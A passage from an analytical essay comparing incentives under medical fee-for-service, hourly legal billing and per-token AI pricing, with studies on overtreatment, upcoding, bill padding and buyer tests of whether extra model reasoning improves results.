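Here *r* is the fee, *c* is the cost of staff and materials for one more service, and *e* is the burden on the doctor of the time and effort it takes. The patient's benefit from that service is *b*, and *α* is the weight the doctor gives to that benefit. When *r* rises, another service becomes worthwhile for the doctor, and she keeps adding services until the benefit falls or the effort grows enough that one more is no longer worthwhile.

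How far the doctor goes depends on how fast *b* falls. Once every broken hip has been repaired, another hip repair would only harm the patient, so a higher fee leads to almost no extra repairs. But many older people have a slight clouding of the eye, and cataract surgery would help a large number of them a little, so a higher fee can lead the doctor to operate on many more people before her concern for patients stops her.

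The effect of a fee change depends on the margin, *r* − *c*. If staff and materials take half of each fee, a 2% rise in fees increases the margin by 4%. A doctor who buys an MRI scanner pays a large sum once and very little for each scan after that, so almost the whole fee for an extra scan is profit. Doctors other than radiologists performed only 13% of Medicare's MRI scans but accounted for most of the growth when fees rose, and they could refer patients to their own scanners. The MRI estimates are imprecise, but scanner purchases would help explain why the response took several years to build.

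### Whether the extra care helped

Clemens and Gottlieb looked at roughly 800,000 people with heart disease to find out whether the extra care helped them. When fees rose 1%, these patients received about 0.9% more care, including many more procedures in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries. The fee increase had no clear effect on how many died within four years, and the share who went to hospital with a heart attack rose slightly.

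The estimates differed by age. Among patients aged 65 to 74, a 1% rise in fees lowered the chance of dying within four years by about 0.13 percentage points. For patients aged 75 and over, the estimate was an increase, though it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older group also appeared to receive more of the additional care. If both findings are right, doctors gave more of the extra treatment to the patients it helped least. Insurance claims record deaths and hospital stays but not pain or mobility, so the study could have missed other improvements.

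For 475,834 patients with lower back pain, higher fees led to more office visits and physiotherapy. There was no detectable increase in spinal surgery or steroid injections, which carry greater risks, although the estimates were too rough to rule one out. The heart procedures suggest that risk doesn't always hold doctors back.

Vaccination is the clearest case where more volume helps patients. Cochrane's *Payment methods for healthcare providers in outpatient healthcare settings*, a 2021 systematic review, found moderate-certainty evidence that raising fees increases childhood immunisation by about 25%. Each child needs a known number of doses and many children miss some, so the extra doses doctors give when they are paid more are mostly ones that children needed.

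### A laboratory in which the right amount is known

None of these studies could observe directly how many services were too many, because there is no record of the correct quantity of treatment for a real patient. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues solved this by choosing the correct quantity themselves. They had 42 medical students in Bonn act as physicians for 15 imaginary patients, providing between 0 and 10 services to each. A screen showed the student's profit and the patient's benefit, both in money, for every possible choice.

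Twenty students were paid a fee for each service, and 22 received a fixed €0.60 per patient (capitation). Costs were the same in both groups. To give the students a reason to care about the patients, the researchers donated the money representing the patients' benefit to a charity, which used it for cataract operations in Zimbabwe.

| Patient's health | Best number of services | Average under fees | Average under capitation | Benefit lost under fees | Benefit lost under capitation |
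|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 | 15% | 7% |
| Intermediate | 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 | 9% | 15% |
| Poor | 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 | 6% | 17% |
| All patients | 5 | 6.60 | 4.40 | 10% | 13% |

On average, students paid a fee for each service gave 32% more services than patients needed, and those paid a fixed amount per patient (capitation) gave 12% fewer. Overtreatment fell mainly on the healthiest patients, who needed little. Undertreatment fell mainly on sicker patients because their care cost more. Under capitation, the best care cost the student 41% of the fixed payment for a patient in poor health, but less than 8% for a healthy one. The difference in lost patient benefit between the two systems was statistically significant only for healthy patients.

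One of the five illnesses shows the role of the margin especially clearly. Its fees were set so that the student's profit peaked at five services instead of ten. Every student paid by fee gave exactly five services to the patient who needed five. The patient who needed seven received too few, even though each service earned a fee.

Money was far from the only influence on the students, who chose the most profitable quantity in only 8% of decisions. Six of the 42 gave every patient the best care. The stakes were small, at about €7 per student, and practising doctors have habits and reputations that the students lacked. *Looking inside the lab*, a 2024 review of experiments of this kind, reports that medical students respond less to financial incentives than other students do. A test on non-medical students would therefore exaggerate the effect.

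In *Custom-made health-care*, Keser, Montmarquette and colleagues (2020) gave each participant some patients under fees and others under capitation. The participants adjusted their care to how each patient's treatment was paid for, which rules out the explanation that one group happened to contain more generous people.

### Paying by the patient, the diagnosis or the episode

Capitation makes every service a cost to the doctor, which removes the incentive to provide too much care but creates one to provide too little. It also gives doctors a reason to prefer signing up healthy patients over sick ones. A related British scheme gave general practitioners a fixed budget for their patients' hospital care, which was open to manipulation because it was based on how much care those patients had used before. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues cite evidence that doctors increased hospital activity before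 joining, which raised their budgets, and cut it afterwards to keep the surplus.

Since the mid-1980s, Medicare has paid hospitals a fixed amount for each admission, depending on the patient's diagnosis group. An extra day in bed or an extra blood test no longer brings in more money, but recording a more serious diagnosis does. Hospitals have exploited this by moving patients into better-paid groups, which is called upcoding.

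Researchers struggle to isolate the effect of a higher price because Medicare normally raises a price when treatment has become more expensive, and sicker patients would explain both changes. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, found an exception in a 1988 reform. Many diagnoses had two codes. The higher-paying code covered patients who were at least 70 or had complications, and the lower-paying code covered everybody else. Medicare decided that age alone made little difference to costs and dropped it from the definition. It then recalculated the prices, which rose by an average of 11% for the higher-paying codes and fell by 6% for the lower-paying ones.

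Suppose the two codes had paid $6,000 and $4,000. After average changes, they would pay $6,660 and $3,760, and the reward for recording a complication would grow from $2,000 to $2,900. Hospitals responded by moving more patients into the upper code where the gap had widened more, and for-profit hospitals did so most. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary of the research, puts the extra income at $330 million to $425 million a year.

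The care itself barely changed, because it was easier to change the record than the treatment. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses or treated them more intensively. The hospitals spent the extra money across all diagnoses.

Upcoding can make records more accurate, as when a hospital starts listing complications it used to leave out because they now affect its income. According to The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs*, Medicare expected some of this and lowered its rates in advance. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of pneumonia and other respiratory cases in the highest-paying categories rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals and by 23 points at for-profit ones. Better record-keeping alone does not obviously explain why the increase was more than twice as large at for-profit hospitals.

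The problem has persisted. The Angry Bear blog post *Upcoding Linked to Up to Two-Thirds of Payment Growth* quotes a study of hospitals in five American states from 2011 to 2019. Discharges in the highest-intensity categories rose by 41%, while changes in the patients and hospitals would have explained a rise of only 13%. The size of that gap depends on how well the researchers adjusted for sicker patients.

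Bundled payment uses a still larger unit, a whole episode of care. In 2016 Medicare introduced it for hip and knee replacements and randomly chose the metropolitan areas that had to take part. Each hospital became responsible for the cost of the operation and the following 90 days of care. Hospitals could earn a bonus if spending stayed below a target and could eventually owe money if it went over.

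*Two-Year Evaluation of Mandatory Bundled Payments for Joint Replacement* (Barnett, Wilcock and colleagues, 2019) compared 75 areas assigned to bundled payments with 121 that were not. Spending per episode fell by $812 (3.1%) more in the areas with bundled payments, with no significant change in complications. Most of the saving came from sending fewer patients to nursing and rehabilitation facilities after the operation. Whether a patient recovers in a facility or at home is often a matter of judgement, so hospitals could reduce this spending without changing the surgery. But a bundle still pays for each replacement, so it gives surgeons no financial reason to advise against one.

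### How large the response is

The Cochrane review covers 27 studies of care outside hospitals, 12 of them randomised trials. Adding fees to an existing payment method may lead to 37% more services, with a confidence interval from 7% to 76%, but the reviewers have low certainty in that estimate. They found the evidence too weak to determine whether pure fee-for-service produces more care overall than salary or capitation. Their search included studies only up to March 2019.

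Some studies have found no effect. Conrad, Maynard and colleagues found that how doctors were paid had no significant relation to their patients' visits, hospital days or costs. The patients' age and the generosity of their insurance mattered more. In a randomised trial of 693 children, Valdez, Ware and Manning (1989) found no difference in total spending between a prepaid plan and several fee-for-service plans. Families who had to pay part of each fee used less care, including preventive care, so charging patients can reduce volume but can also cut useful services along with useless ones.

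The results conflict less than they seem to, because total use can hide large changes in its parts. In Copenhagen, total contacts returned to the county trend within about a year, while the tests that carried a fee kept rising. A study that counted only visits would have found no lasting effect from the fees.

In studies of particular services, the change in volume ranged from almost nothing to several times the percentage change in the fee. It was large when the doctor kept most of the fee, when the patient had little reason to object, and when a reasonable colleague might have recommended for or against the service. Volume changed much less when the doctor received a fixed fee for something the patient clearly needed or clearly didn't need. The studies support this pattern better than they support any single figure for the effect of fee-for-service, because their percentages depend on the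 fee, the service and what the doctor earned before.

Flierman and Groenewegen recommended paying separate fees for services whose proper use the profession agrees on, and strengthening that agreement through published standards and review by colleagues. Quebec tried replacing full fees with a basic wage and smaller fees. Doctors there then provided fewer services and spent longer on each, according to research that Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues describe.

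## What hourly legal billing shows, and how far both professions resemble AI

Hourly legal billing is closer to per-token pricing than a doctor's fee is, because the lawyer charges for time rather than for a particular test or treatment. American lawyers used to send their clients a single figure "for services rendered". In 1958 the American Bar Association (ABA) reported that lawyers' earnings had not kept up with inflation and urged them to record their hours. Firms first used these records to check their fees internally and later billed clients directly for the recorded hours. In a national survey for Ross's *How Widespread Is Unethical Billing?* (2007), 82% of the lawyers who replied said they billed mainly by time.

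### False hours and needless hours

Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour and bills a client for ten hours' work on a contract when she worked only eight. She has taken $800 by lying about her hours, which is fraud.

If she worked all ten hours but spent two of them researching a point she already knew to be settled, the client is also $800 worse off, yet the bill is accurate. To win a dispute, the client would have to show how long a competent lawyer would have needed, and the lawyer could answer that she was being careful. Billing needless hours may breach her professional duty to charge a reasonable fee, but it is hard to call it fraud without evidence of what she was thinking.

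Billing for hours nobody worked is the legal counterpart of misreporting tokens, and working needless hours is the counterpart of padding output. The terms can be confusing, because lawyers usually use "bill padding" to mean the first practice.

Double billing falls between the two. A lawyer who spends a three-hour flight to one client working on another client's case might charge each of them for three hours. Each bill looks correct by itself, but together they total six hours when only three passed.

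Lawyers can be disbarred for billing enough needless hours, though few cases are as clear as the one described in *Overbilling Leads to Disbarment*. A New Jersey lawyer said his work on an estate was necessary to save it $23,243 in tax, but he billed about six times that amount. An expert for the ethics committee thought the job should have taken no more than 30 hours and cost no more than $12,000, and the lawyer offered no expert of his own.

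### What lawyers admit to

Ross surveyed lawyers in 1991, 1995 and 2007. In the last survey, 54.6% admitted sometimes performing unnecessary tasks to increase their billable hours, up from 40.3% in 1995. Overlawyered's *Bill padding, and lots of it* (2007) reports that the share who admitted double billing rose from 23% to 34.7% over roughly the same period, while the share who considered it unethical fell from 64.7% to 51.8%.

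These figures are weak evidence of how common the practices are. According to Trusted Advisor's *Dewey, Cheatham and Howe*, Ross polled 5,000 lawyers in 2007 and 251 responded. About 137 of them admitted to unnecessary work. The true share among the 5,000 could be anywhere from under 3%, if none of the lawyers who didn't respond had done the same, to almost 98%, if all of them had. The increase since 1995 could also reflect a change in who chose to reply.

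Two thirds of the respondents said they had "specific knowledge" of bill padding, but they had not necessarily padded bills themselves. Law Department Management Blog's *High rate of bill padding, according to 1996 survey?* points out, about a similar result from Ross's earlier survey, that the phrase covers padding of any amount at any time. A lawyer who saw a colleague add half an hour 20 years ago could truthfully answer yes.

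British lawyers gave similar answers in an anonymous online poll by the legal website RollOnFriday. Of nearly 900 respondents, 35.5% admitted billing for time they had not worked, and 13% said they did so regularly, according to Irish Legal News's *London: Lawyers' survey on 'timesheet padding' raises eyebrows*. These respondents also chose to take part, so lawyers with a grievance about billing targets may have been more likely to respond. Others may have lied despite the anonymity.

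Invoices can reveal overbilling that lawyers don't admit to. An analysis of legal bills from about 100 companies found that 21% of lawyers rounded their time up to the next half hour or hour in 2015, according to ABA Journal's *Red-flag billing practices chronicled*. For a partner billing 2,000 hours a year, this could add about $29,000 to a year's bills. But invoices can reveal only practices that leave a pattern in the numbers, and an afternoon of unnecessary research looks the same on a bill as an afternoon of necessary work.

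### Hourly fees against a share of the winnings

Many lawyers who represent injured people work for a contingency fee. They receive a share of whatever the client wins, often a third, and nothing if the client loses. Researchers usually study the effects of hourly billing by comparing these lawyers with those who bill by the hour.

*The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort* (Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues, 1985) gives an example of how incentives differ between contingency and hourly fees. A lawyer can settle a case for $6,000 after 20 hours, or work another 40 hours and win $12,000 at trial. With a one-third contingency fee, settling earns her $2,000, or $100 an hour. The trial would earn her another $2,000, but at only $50 an hour, so she would do better to settle and take on a new case. Her client would then receive $4,000 less. A lawyer who charges $100 an hour earns an extra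 $4,000 from the trial whatever the verdict.

Kritzer and colleagues tested the idea by interviewing 371 hourly and 267 contingency-fee lawyers about cases drawn at random from 12 American courts. They used 30 characteristics of the case, the lawyer and the client to estimate how long each type of lawyer would spend on the same case. For the average case the difference was small, about 50 hours for an hourly lawyer and 46 for a contingency-fee lawyer.

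In small cases the gap was wider. With $6,000 at stake, hourly lawyers spent roughly 32 hours and contingency-fee lawyers 25. Above $10,000 the difference was not statistically significant, and in the largest cases the contingency-fee lawyers seemed to work longer, which makes sense if a third of the winnings is enough to justify the effort. The small cases matter, though, because the median case in state courts involved about $4,500.

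The hourly lawyers may have spent seven hours more because they did too much, because the contingency-fee lawyers did too little, or both. Kritzer and colleagues found no relationship between the contingency-fee lawyers' hours and their clients' results. The lawyers also reported their own hours, about two years after the cases closed. And 71% of the hourly lawyers represented defendants, whose cases may need different work.

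Some states limit contingency fees, which allows another comparison. Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, concluded that hourly fees encourage weak lawsuits and delay settlements. Tabarrok gives the figures in Marginal Revolution's *Give the Lawyer his Cut* (2005). Where states restricted contingency fees, plaintiffs dropped 18% of cases before trial without a settlement, compared with 5% where lawyers could take their usual third. Medical malpractice cases took 22% longer to settle in the restrictive states. In Florida, settlement times rose 13% in the 300 days after the state limited contingency fees in 1985.

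A lawyer who earns nothing from a lost case has much more reason to turn away weak cases than a lawyer paid by the hour. But Helland and Tabarrok inferred that limits on contingency fees moved lawyers to hourly fees, and Tabarrok (2005) concedes in *More on Contingent Fees* that "there could be other explanations". For instance, a lower cap makes each case worth less to a lawyer who stays on a contingency fee, so she may give it less attention.

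Class actions, in which one lawyer sues on behalf of a large group, come closer to showing the effects of hourly pay. Some courts award the lawyer a percentage of the settlement, while others use the lodestar method, in which the judge multiplies the lawyer's hours by a local hourly rate.

Helland and Klick (2006), in *The Impact of Attorney Compensation on the Timing of Settlements*, work out when a lodestar lawyer should settle. Suppose she has built up fees of *S* during negotiations, a trial would add *L*, and her chance of winning is *p*. If she loses, she gets nothing. Going to trial therefore pays only if

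*p* × (*S* + *L*) > *S*.

If she has an even chance of winning, going to trial pays more than settling only if the trial would earn her more than all the negotiations so far. That is unlikely, since negotiations in their data lasted 896 days on average and trials lasted 9.5 days. Her most profitable plan is to keep negotiating until just before the trial and then settle.

The timing of settlements fits this plan. Helland and Klick studied 408 class actions in four federal districts. Where courts often used the lodestar method, cases were less likely to settle early and became more likely to settle as the trial approached. Where courts usually awarded a percentage, the opposite happened. The researchers knew how often courts in each district used each method but not what each lawyer expected, and the four districts may differ in other ways.

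### Two states change how they pay defence lawyers

American states must provide a lawyer for defendants who could go to prison and cannot afford one, and they often hire private lawyers for some of this work. Two states switched these lawyers from hourly pay to a flat fee per case, which allowed researchers to track how many hours the lawyers worked and what happened to their clients.

In late 2012, South Carolina switched from paying criminal defense lawyers by the hour to paying them a flat fee of $900 a case. The hourly rate had been $40 or $50 for work outside court and $60 or $75 in court, and the flat fee was about $100 more than the average case had cost before. Schwall (2017), in *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense*, examined more than 20,000 cases and found that lawyers reported 48% fewer hours under the flat fee, after allowing for the lawyer,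 the county and the seriousness of the charge.

Some of the drop in recorded hours may have come from less exaggeration, because lawyers on a flat fee had no reason to overstate their time. Schwall therefore looked separately at time in court, which judges and court staff can see. Lawyers on the flat fee were about 25% less likely to go to court, and when they went they spent about 30% less time there, so at least part of the drop was a real reduction in work.

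The flat fee did not clearly harm clients. Their sentences were about three months shorter under it, though this could be due to chance, and the rate of guilty outcomes did not noticeably change.

In 2017, North Carolina switched six counties to flat fees and kept hourly pay in others. It based the fees on the average time lawyers had spent on each type of case, so that expected pay stayed similar. *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) found that hours fell much less but that the change seriously harmed defendants.

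| | South Carolina | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Reported hours per case | 48% fewer | 11% fewer |
| Convictions | No clear change | 11% more likely |
| Punishment | Sentences three months shorter, possibly by chance | Incarceration 37% more likely |
| Comparison group for outcomes | Salaried public defenders | Counties still on hourly pay |

In North Carolina, the conviction rate rose by 4.7 percentage points and the incarceration rate by 4.6. The additional convictions came from guilty pleas. Lawyers finished cases 25% sooner and were 36% more likely to finish a case on the day they first met the defendant.

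Several differences could explain why the larger cut in hours did less damage. South Carolina could drop a lawyer who performed badly, which it could not do under the old system. Its hourly records may also have contained more false hours, and cutting those harms no client. Or Schwall may have missed the harm, because the court records did not show which lawyers were paid by the state and which were hired by defendants.

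North Carolina offers the better test of outcomes because Lee could identify the affected lawyers, and his results held up when he compared them with estimates for randomly chosen groups of six counties. Some of the extra hours lawyers worked because of hourly pay evidently helped their clients.

### Rules for honest bills

The ABA's Formal Opinion 93-379 (December 1993) sets out what lawyers who bill by the hour may charge. States write their own rules for lawyers, and some have adopted the opinion. The Alabama State Bar did so in *Guidelines for billing by lawyers for professional fees, disbursements, and other expenses* (1994).

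The opinion's clearest rule, as quoted by the D.C. Bar, is that an hourly lawyer is "never justified in charging a client for hours not actually expended". The opinion also prohibits double billing. For example, a lawyer who attends one court session for several clients may not charge each of them for the whole time (Alabama State Bar, 2005).

Bills must also contain enough detail for the client to understand them. According to the opinion, as quoted by the North Carolina State Bar, a single total for unidentified services will often be too little. Lawyers must not profit from expenses either. In a passage quoted by the law firm Stinson, the ABA explains that lawyers sell legal services, not "photocopy paper, tuna fish sandwiches, computer time or messenger services".

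Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies the rule that lawyers billing by the hour may charge only for time actually worked to generative AI. If an AI tool cuts a five-hour memo to one hour, a lawyer charging $400 an hour must bill $400 instead of $2,000. This protects the client from paying for four hours that the lawyer didn't work, but the lawyer loses $1,600 by working faster unless she fills the time with other paid work. Thomson Reuters calls the opinion's discussion of fees concerning, and LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* says the opinion "misfires" on the subject.

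The rules depend on somebody noticing a violation. Law Department Management Blog's *Unethical to bill Client A for travel and Client B for work* notes that neither client could easily prove double billing, and that even the partner who sends the bill might miss it. Large companies therefore give their law firms billing guidelines. These commonly require a separate entry for each task and approval before expensive research, and limit how many lawyers may attend a meeting. Software or an outside auditor then checks the invoices.

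Separate entries help because a block bill, which lists several tasks under one total, hides how long each took. In the 2015 invoice analysis, 40% of the lawyers had submitted at least one block bill. With itemised entries, an auditor can question six hours billed for a routine letter. She still has to judge how long the letter should have taken, and she usually has to trust the lawyer about how long it did take.

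### Why the billable hour has lasted

Helland and Tabarrok note that lawyers often charge flat fees for divorces and wills, where the work is fairly predictable. Contingency fees suit injury claims because the client may have no money until the case is won. A large commercial lawsuit is harder to price in advance because its cost depends partly on what the other side does. Kritzer and colleagues found that each brief the opponent filed was associated with almost nine more hours of work by an hourly lawyer. An hourly rate leaves the client with the risk of this extra work, which a flat fee would shift to the firm.

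Firms also use hours to manage their staff. RollOnFriday's *It's hard not to inflate, when others are doing it* quotes a complaint that firms offer fixed fees while still basing pay, targets and promotion on billable hours. A young lawyer in such a firm has a reason to record more time even on a fixed-fee case, where the extra hours cost the firm money.

The North Carolina results suggest that clients also have reasons to be wary of flat fees. A flat fee protects them from paying for needless hours, but it rewards the lawyer for stopping early, and a client who can't tell how much work a case needs may not notice if the lawyer does too little. Most American states also ban contingency fees in criminal cases, so a defence lawyer there cannot charge only for an acquittal.

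### Doctors, lawyers and AI providers

Doctors, lawyers and AI providers all know more about the work than the buyer does, strongly influence how much of it gets done, and may earn more by doing more. They differ mainly in who gets the money and what the buyer can do about it.

| | Doctor charging fees | Lawyer charging by the hour | Provider charging by the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The doctor | The lawyer | The model |
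| Who earns from extra work | The doctor or practice | The lawyer or firm | The company |
| Reach of one decision | Usually one patient | Usually one case | Possibly every customer |
| Can the buyer repeat the job with less work? | Rarely | Rarely | Often, for a few cents |
| Can the buyer set a hard limit? | By refusing care | By agreeing a budget | By capping tokens |
| What binds the seller | Licence, professional duty and law | Licence, professional duty and law | Contract and general law |

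A model isn't paid more for a long answer, and cutting the token price overnight would not change its training. A company that wanted more tokens would have to act through training, default settings or added instructions. The sizes of the effects in medicine and law therefore cannot be used to predict how much longer answers would become if token prices rose. The response to higher Medicare fees, for example, came from thousands of doctors adjusting their own decisions.

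One such decision can also affect far more people than a lawyer's timesheet does. At $20 per million tokens, a thousand needless tokens add two cents to the cost of an answer, which few buyers would notice. Over 10 million answers, that comes to $200,000. Class actions have a similar weakness, since each member has too little at stake to check the lawyer's hours. But a company that makes a million requests a month would lose $20,000 a month, so it has good reason to investigate.

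An API buyer can also investigate more easily than a client or patient. Kritzer and colleagues needed a statistical model with 30 variables to estimate how two lawyers would have handled the same case, whereas an API buyer can send the same request twice at different effort settings. Detecting a small change takes many runs, but 130 runs at five cents each cost $6.50. Repeating a request works less well when an agent has already sent emails or changed a database, and the buyer must be able to judge the results.

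Professional duty protects AI customers less than it protects legal clients or patients. A lawyer who invents hours can lose her licence, and a doctor's concern for patients can limit unnecessary treatment even when that treatment is profitable. An AI provider that invents tokens may be sued, but it has no professional licence that can be revoked. Evidence that conscience restrained doctors or medical students therefore doesn't show that it would restrain an AI company, though reputation and competition may.

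The findings that apply best to AI do not depend on the seller being human. Doctors changed their behaviour most where colleagues disagreed about the right amount of care. There is likewise no agreed amount of reasoning for a strategy memo, so a provider would find it easier to sell too much for a memo than for a task with a known sequence of steps. Fixed payments can also lead to too little work in any of these markets. A company selling AI at a flat price saves money when the model stops early, much as North Carolina's lawyers saved time through quick guilty pleas.

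Some needless work comes from perfectionism rather than greed. Kritzer and colleagues asked lawyers how likely they were to spend extra time on marginal improvements to a document. Hourly lawyers spent about seven more hours per case for each step up the three-point scale, while lawyers on contingency fees showed no increase. Hourly billing let perfectionists do the extra work, and their clients paid for it whatever the motive.

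## Testing whether extra reasoning and tool calls were needed

An API buyer can repeat a job with less reasoning or fewer tool calls and check whether the results get worse. But costs vary so much between runs that a buyer who compares them carelessly can see waste where there is none.

### A test any buyer can run

1. Choose tasks from real work, and decide how to judge the results before running anything.
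2. Change one setting, such as the reasoning effort or access to a tool. Keep the model, prompt, output limit and prices the same.
3. Run each task several times under each setting, alternating the order.
4. Add up the cost of every attempt, including wrong answers, empty answers and runs that hit the limit.
5. Divide the total by the number of tasks done correctly, which gives the cost per completed task.

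The cost per completed task should include failed attempts, because the buyer pays for them too. Suppose a model costs 2 cents a call at low effort and gets half its tasks right, and costs 3 cents at high effort and gets 90% right. Low effort is a third cheaper per call, but each completed task costs 4 cents, compared with 3.3 cents at high effort.

If the more expensive setting also completes more tasks, the buyer should look at how much each additional completed task costs, as in the earlier comparison of Terra and Fable.

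Moon used the same 30 competition problems to test the effort setting on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The model attempted each problem five times with effort set to "high" and five times with the setting left out. Moon sorted the calls into five outcomes (correct, wrong, no answer because of the output limit, no answer for another reason, or provider failure) and kept the cost of every call.

| | Effort left unset | Effort set to "high" |
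|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 137 of 150 | 139 of 150 |
| Average cost per call | $0.0700 | $0.0803 |
| Median cost per call | $0.0409 | $0.0417 |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.0766 | $0.0867 |

Both sets of calls should have run at the same effort, because Anthropic's documentation gave "high" as the default for Sonnet 5. The comparison therefore doesn't show that high effort costs 13% more per correct answer and achieves almost nothing.

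The gap in average cost is still larger than chance would usually produce, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.0 cents. Moon always queued the explicit "high" call first, so a change in the service between the two calls could have contributed. A few expensive calls also strongly affect the size of the gap. On one problem, four of the five "high" calls gave wrong answers or cost little, but the fifth was correct and cost 39 cents, and that call accounts for about a quarter of the gap.

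Buyers can first run the same batch twice on the same setting to see how much the cost varies. If the two runs differ by 10%, a 10% saving from a new setting is weak evidence that the new setting costs less.

### What thirty problems can settle

Thirty problems were enough to show a large difference in cost. The 95% interval for the average cost per call is 1.7 to 3.0 cents for Terra and 11 to 37 cents for Fable. Fable's interval is so wide partly because one call cost $1.99, almost a third of the $6.47 that Moon spent on all 30.

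There were too few problems to show a small difference in accuracy. A model that solves only 88% of such problems could match Fable's perfect score by luck. Accuracy differed by 1.3 percentage points between the two sets of Sonnet calls, with an interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 4.7. If the settings had differed in effort, each extra correct answer would have cost about 77 cents at the measured difference and 22 cents at the top of the interval, while at the bottom accuracy would have fallen despite the extra spending.

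Repeating the calls doesn't make up for testing too few problems. Five attempts at one problem show how consistently the model performs on that problem. To reliably detect a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95%, a buyer would need a little over 400 problems for each setting, or somewhat fewer if both settings are tested on the same problems.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, compared low, high and maximum effort in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The study used five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. Smékal wrote 12 descriptions of each bug and ran each description 15 times at each effort level, for a total of 2,700 runs. The typical cost was 11.7 cents at low effort and 56.1 cents at maximum.

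The model solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time. Even if every failure on those four had happened at low effort, the model would still have succeeded 94% of the time at that setting. Maximum effort could then have raised the success rate by at most six percentage points for 44 extra cents, which is worthwhile only if a fix is worth more than about $7. Many fixes are worth that, but a buyer whose tests detect the failure can rerun the job at low effort for another 12 cents.

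The buyer's instructions also affect the bill. When Smékal cut a full description down to a short statement of what the user wanted, costs rose by 30% on average and by 115% on one task, with no clear change in the share of bugs fixed. Before blaming the model for padding, a deployer should check whether the prompt left out something the model had to work out.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Changing the effort setting can show that a model reasons too much, but not where in its reasoning it stopped making progress. Researchers can find that point in open-weight models, because they can read the reasoning, cut it off and make the model answer.

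Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this with six models and 963 questions. Each model reasoned through each question 16 times, using about 8,300 tokens on average. The researchers split each reasoning trace into steps of roughly 256 tokens. After each step, they had the model generate 16 answers from the reasoning up to that point.

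Let *L*(*k*) be the number of reasoning tokens kept after step *k*, and *P*(*k*) the share of the 16 answers that were correct. If *k*\* is the earliest step at which *P* reaches its highest value and *n* is the last step, then

overthinking ratio = 1 − *L*(*k*\*) / *L*(*n*)

accuracy drop = *P*(*k*\*) − *P*(*n*).

For example, if accuracy first peaks at 80% after 3,000 tokens and has fallen to 70% by the end, at 8,000 tokens, the overthinking ratio is 62.5% and the drop is 10 percentage points.

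| Questions | Reasoning after the peak | Accuracy drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 57% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 79% | 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 61% | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 60% | 12.4 |
| Average | 64% | 9.0 |

Reasoning doubled the share of questions the models got right, from 36% with none of it to 72% with all of it. But most later steps left accuracy unchanged, and among those that did change it, steps that lowered accuracy became more common relative to steps that raised it as the reasoning went on.

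The drop is probably smaller than it looks, because Guan and colleagues picked the best stopping point after seeing the results. Suppose a model has a steady 70% chance of being right at each of 32 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the highest-scoring cut will average about 91% by luck alone. The formula would then give a drop of 21 points even though the extra reasoning did no harm. This error is smaller for questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

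Guan and colleagues' own checks show this effect. The average drop was 11.1 points with four answers per cut and 9.0 with 16, and the share of reasoning after the peak fell from 75% to 64%. Both would probably fall further with more answers.

The possible savings calculated in hindsight are also larger than a buyer could achieve. If someone could pick the ideal stopping point for every trace, the models would match their full accuracy with a budget of 14% of the tokens. They would need 35% with the ideal token limit for each question, and 71% if the only choice were between full reasoning and none. The three published stopping methods that Guan and colleagues tested all fell short of these ideals. A buyer who picks one effort setting for a whole workload has less control than someone who can set a different limit for each question.

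### Comparing long and short answers that follow one plan

Another way to measure padding is to let a model finish its reasoning several times and compare the long attempts with the short ones. A simple comparison is misleading because models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly, so long attempts end in wrong answers more often even if the length itself does no harm.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared short and long responses that took the same approach. The researchers sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired short responses with ones at least 1.5 times as long. They hid the numbers before an AI judge decided whether the approaches matched, and a second judge checked the main results.

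For 13 reasoning models, longer responses to MATH-500 problems were 0.5 percentage points less accurate, with an interval from 1.0 points less accurate to almost no difference. But for five models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model, longer responses were 1.9 points more accurate. Models without reasoning training showed no clear gain from longer responses on MATH-500, though some did on easier school problems. In one small Qwen model, longer answers were noticeably more likely to be wrong, but this pattern almost disappeared when Wang and Reid compared responses with the same plan.

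An AI model also labeled the extra text without knowing which responses were correct. Longer responses that won restated or elaborated on points no more often than those that lost, but they more often checked a step or put the result back into the problem to test it. Two answers with the same number of extra tokens can therefore differ in whether those tokens are padding or useful checks.

### Why the two tests disagree about overthinking

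Guan and colleagues found that reasoning past the peak lowered accuracy by nine points, whereas Wang and Reid found that length made almost no difference. Part of the disagreement comes from hindsight, since Wang and Reid compared finished responses and did not search each trace for the point where its answer happened to be best.

They also excluded some real overthinking by holding the plan constant. A model may reach the right answer, start to doubt it and switch to a worse approach. Cutting the trace short catches this mistake, but comparing responses that follow the same plan misses it.

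The choice of questions also matters. Wang and Reid's main results are for MATH-500, where Guan and colleagues found a drop of only 1.8 points, so there is little difference between the studies to explain on the questions they share. Guan and colleagues found the large drops in science and programming, which Wang and Reid's paired comparison didn't cover.

"Overthinking" can mean reasoning that wastes tokens or reasoning that makes the answer worse, and the evidence for waste is much stronger. Guan and colleagues found long stretches of reasoning in which accuracy did not change. In Wang and Reid's pairs of responses, the longer response from most reasoning models used at least 50% more tokens and was no more accurate.

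### When the visible answer is too long

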